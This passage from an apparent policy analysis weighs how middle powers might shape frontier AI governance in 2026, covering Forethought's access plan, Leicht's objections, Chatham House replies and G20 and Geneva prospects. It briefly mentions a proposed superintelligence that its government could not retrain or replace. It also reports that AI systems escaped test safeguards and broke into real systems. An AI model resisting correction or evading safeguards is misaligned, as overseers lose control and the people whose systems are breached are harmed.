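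A second stage would cover the possibility that the United States becomes so powerful that it no longer needs anyone's help. Middle powers would demand a superintelligence that refuses to attack or dominate other countries. This commitment would be binding only if the US government could not retrain or replace the system. Forethought admits that such an irreversible transfer of power to AI might seem insane to Americans and that outsiders could hardly verify it. The first stage is far easier to imagine, but Washington can revoke access it has promised. The June 2026 order against Anthropic took effect even though foreign customers were valuable to the company.

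This plan and the deterrence treaty would compete for the same members. A chip-supplying state could leave the treaty in return for a generous access deal, and Washington would have strong reasons to offer one.

### Leicht's objection

Leicht thinks most of these ambitions are mistaken because middle powers cannot have much influence over how American or Chinese companies develop AI. In his view, campaigners who ask them to try are wasting their credibility. He praises Conjecture and ControlAI for being honest about what such influence would take, but thinks states could not be persuaded to accept their treaty, because it gives members no way to leave and large rewards for defecting. He does not see how a US government would ever let others decide what it may develop, whether through the UN or a smaller group.

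He also thinks the best time for a law with effects abroad has passed. Such laws work best, he argues, when officials can negotiate them quietly and companies get used to complying before politicians take an interest. Presidents and prime ministers now deal with AI themselves, and the US government watches for foreign rules that affect its companies. Foreign pressure may even weaken safety advocates in the United States, because opponents of regulation there can dismiss safety measures as European imports.

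Leicht wants middle powers to concentrate on using AI well and protecting themselves from its misuse. Criminals and terrorists may attack rich countries whose governments have been slow to prepare. Europe could pay for defensive technology as it rearms. He also worries about economic decline. If the United States grew three percentage points faster than another country every year, its economy would double relative to that country's in about 23 years, or in seven if the gap were ten points. A middle power's government could not tax American profits to support its own unemployed.

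Leicht qualifies the objection in two ways. He accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage, although he thinks using it would be economic suicide. He also allows that middle powers might influence development again if they first became much stronger by pursuing their own interests.

### Replies to Leicht

Chatham House researchers dispute his assumption that the politics will stay as they are. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that rapid progress may become possible only after a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious. They do not claim that a crisis is desirable. They want governments to prepare treaty frameworks that diplomats can use at short notice, and to agree in advance on red lines for unacceptable risks. The frameworks would be modular, so that states could adopt one part without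 agreeing on the rest. Governments that have not prepared could be excluded from whatever order the most powerful states improvise.

Leicht has heard a version of this argument from supporters of red lines and answers that a crisis would not make Washington accept foreign control. He may be right, but a frightened US government could still want other countries to report incidents, trace chips or shut down copies of a dangerous model, and it would need agreements with them. Drafting those agreements takes a few lawyers and technical advisers and does not require threatening an ally, so most of Leicht's warnings about retaliation and lost credibility do not apply.

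Matthias Spielkamp, director of the civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, has a different objection to joint statements. He says that negotiating a global agreement will take years, during which companies can carry on unhindered, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He wants the EU and the US government to enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, with prison for executives or fines in the billions. He shares Leicht's doubts about global diplomacy but has much more faith in European law. His case is stronger than that for a new institution because the Commission can already fine developers, although the Commission has not yet fined one and the Act does not provide for prison sentences.

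Leicht's alternative also depends more on influence over developers than he suggests. A country cannot prepare its hospitals for a new hacking ability if it first learns of that ability when attackers use it. Early access to models for an AI institute and prompt incident reports serve national defence as much as they serve any global mission, so governments can ask for both on the grounds of self-interest that Leicht recommends.

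### What 2026 says about the premises

| Premise | Who relies on it | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Members will accept losses together for the sake of safety | LaForge and Orr; Conjecture and ControlAI | None so far; no group has refused a model or supply on these grounds |
| The coalition controls chips and cloud computing | MIRI | Plausible with the United States; false for the September signatories |
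| Washington needs its allies enough to guarantee access | Forethought | Weak; the UAE won better terms on chips, but nobody has a binding guarantee for models |
| Outsiders cannot steer development | Leicht | Strong for limits on training; weaker for testing and fixing models |
| A crisis makes governments act | Wilkinson and colleagues | Partly supported; incidents brought new texts and some plans for law |

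Agreeing on wording has been easy. The call's demands placed no burden on signatories, and it remained open to more of them. Members have taken the most demanding steps on frontier safety, such as the EU's questions to developers and Australia's plans for a regulator, under their own authority. There is no record yet of coalition members taking on burdens for one another.

The past year gives the crisis argument more support. The signatories of the September call cited AI systems that had escaped test safeguards and broken into real systems. Before the summer, few heads of government had signed demands for pre-release tests and shared incident reports. But after the Medicare breach Australia moved towards a domestic law, while the international texts remained voluntary. The summer's incidents also caused limited harm, so they may be a poor guide to how governments would respond to an attack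 that killed people. Governments might then cooperate, or they might blame each other and race harder.

Leicht's view is also only partly right. No outside government has stopped or limited a frontier training run. But companies fix problems that AISI finds, and after the Australian breach OpenAI changed how it notifies victims. Public embarrassment and useful expertise produced these changes, and a coalition does not need threats to use either.

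### Towards Geneva and the G20

British prime minister Andy Burnham wants AI near the top of the agenda when the UK chairs the G20 in 2027, Libnanews reports. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argued in October that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) says Britain can use the presidency to seek global guardrails but needs the support of the United States and China.

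Those two roles are in tension. The G20 works by consensus, so Britain would have to leave out anything that Washington or Beijing rejects. A group of willing middle powers could agree on stricter tests, but it would not include the countries where the main developers are based. Britain could try to do both by offering AISI's methods to the whole G20 while a smaller group commits to using them. Støre has asked for the G7 and the British presidency to take up the September call, which would give Burnham a text to start from, though his government has not signed it. Japan may prefer a loose arrangement. Its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported exchanges on risk assessment after the Paris meeting but stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways.

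The talks between the United States and China could make agreement at the G20 easier, since their planned incident channel would serve some of the same purpose as the shared reporting that the Norway–Finland signatories want. But a channel between those two governments might not have alerted the Australian government to the Medicare breach. Middle powers could ask both sides to pass on warnings about systems in third countries, which is a smaller request than joining the talks. President Trump still rejects "globalist regulation", which makes anything like a supervisory body much less likely.

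Norway will continue this work regionally in 2027, when it will chair the digital cooperation of the Nordic and Baltic countries and make frontier AI safety its main priority, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Six of the eight countries in that group signed the September call. A group this size could agree on a common form for reporting incidents without waiting for the UN.

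Switzerland is due to host the next global AI summit in Geneva in June 2027, seven months after the Paris Call. The summit could serve as a deadline for the promises made in Paris, which have none. Developers and AI institutes could bring their first results for the public repository, in a common format that a ministry with two AI specialists could read. This would require only the cooperation that the companies have already promised, not a treaty or the consent of the United States and China.
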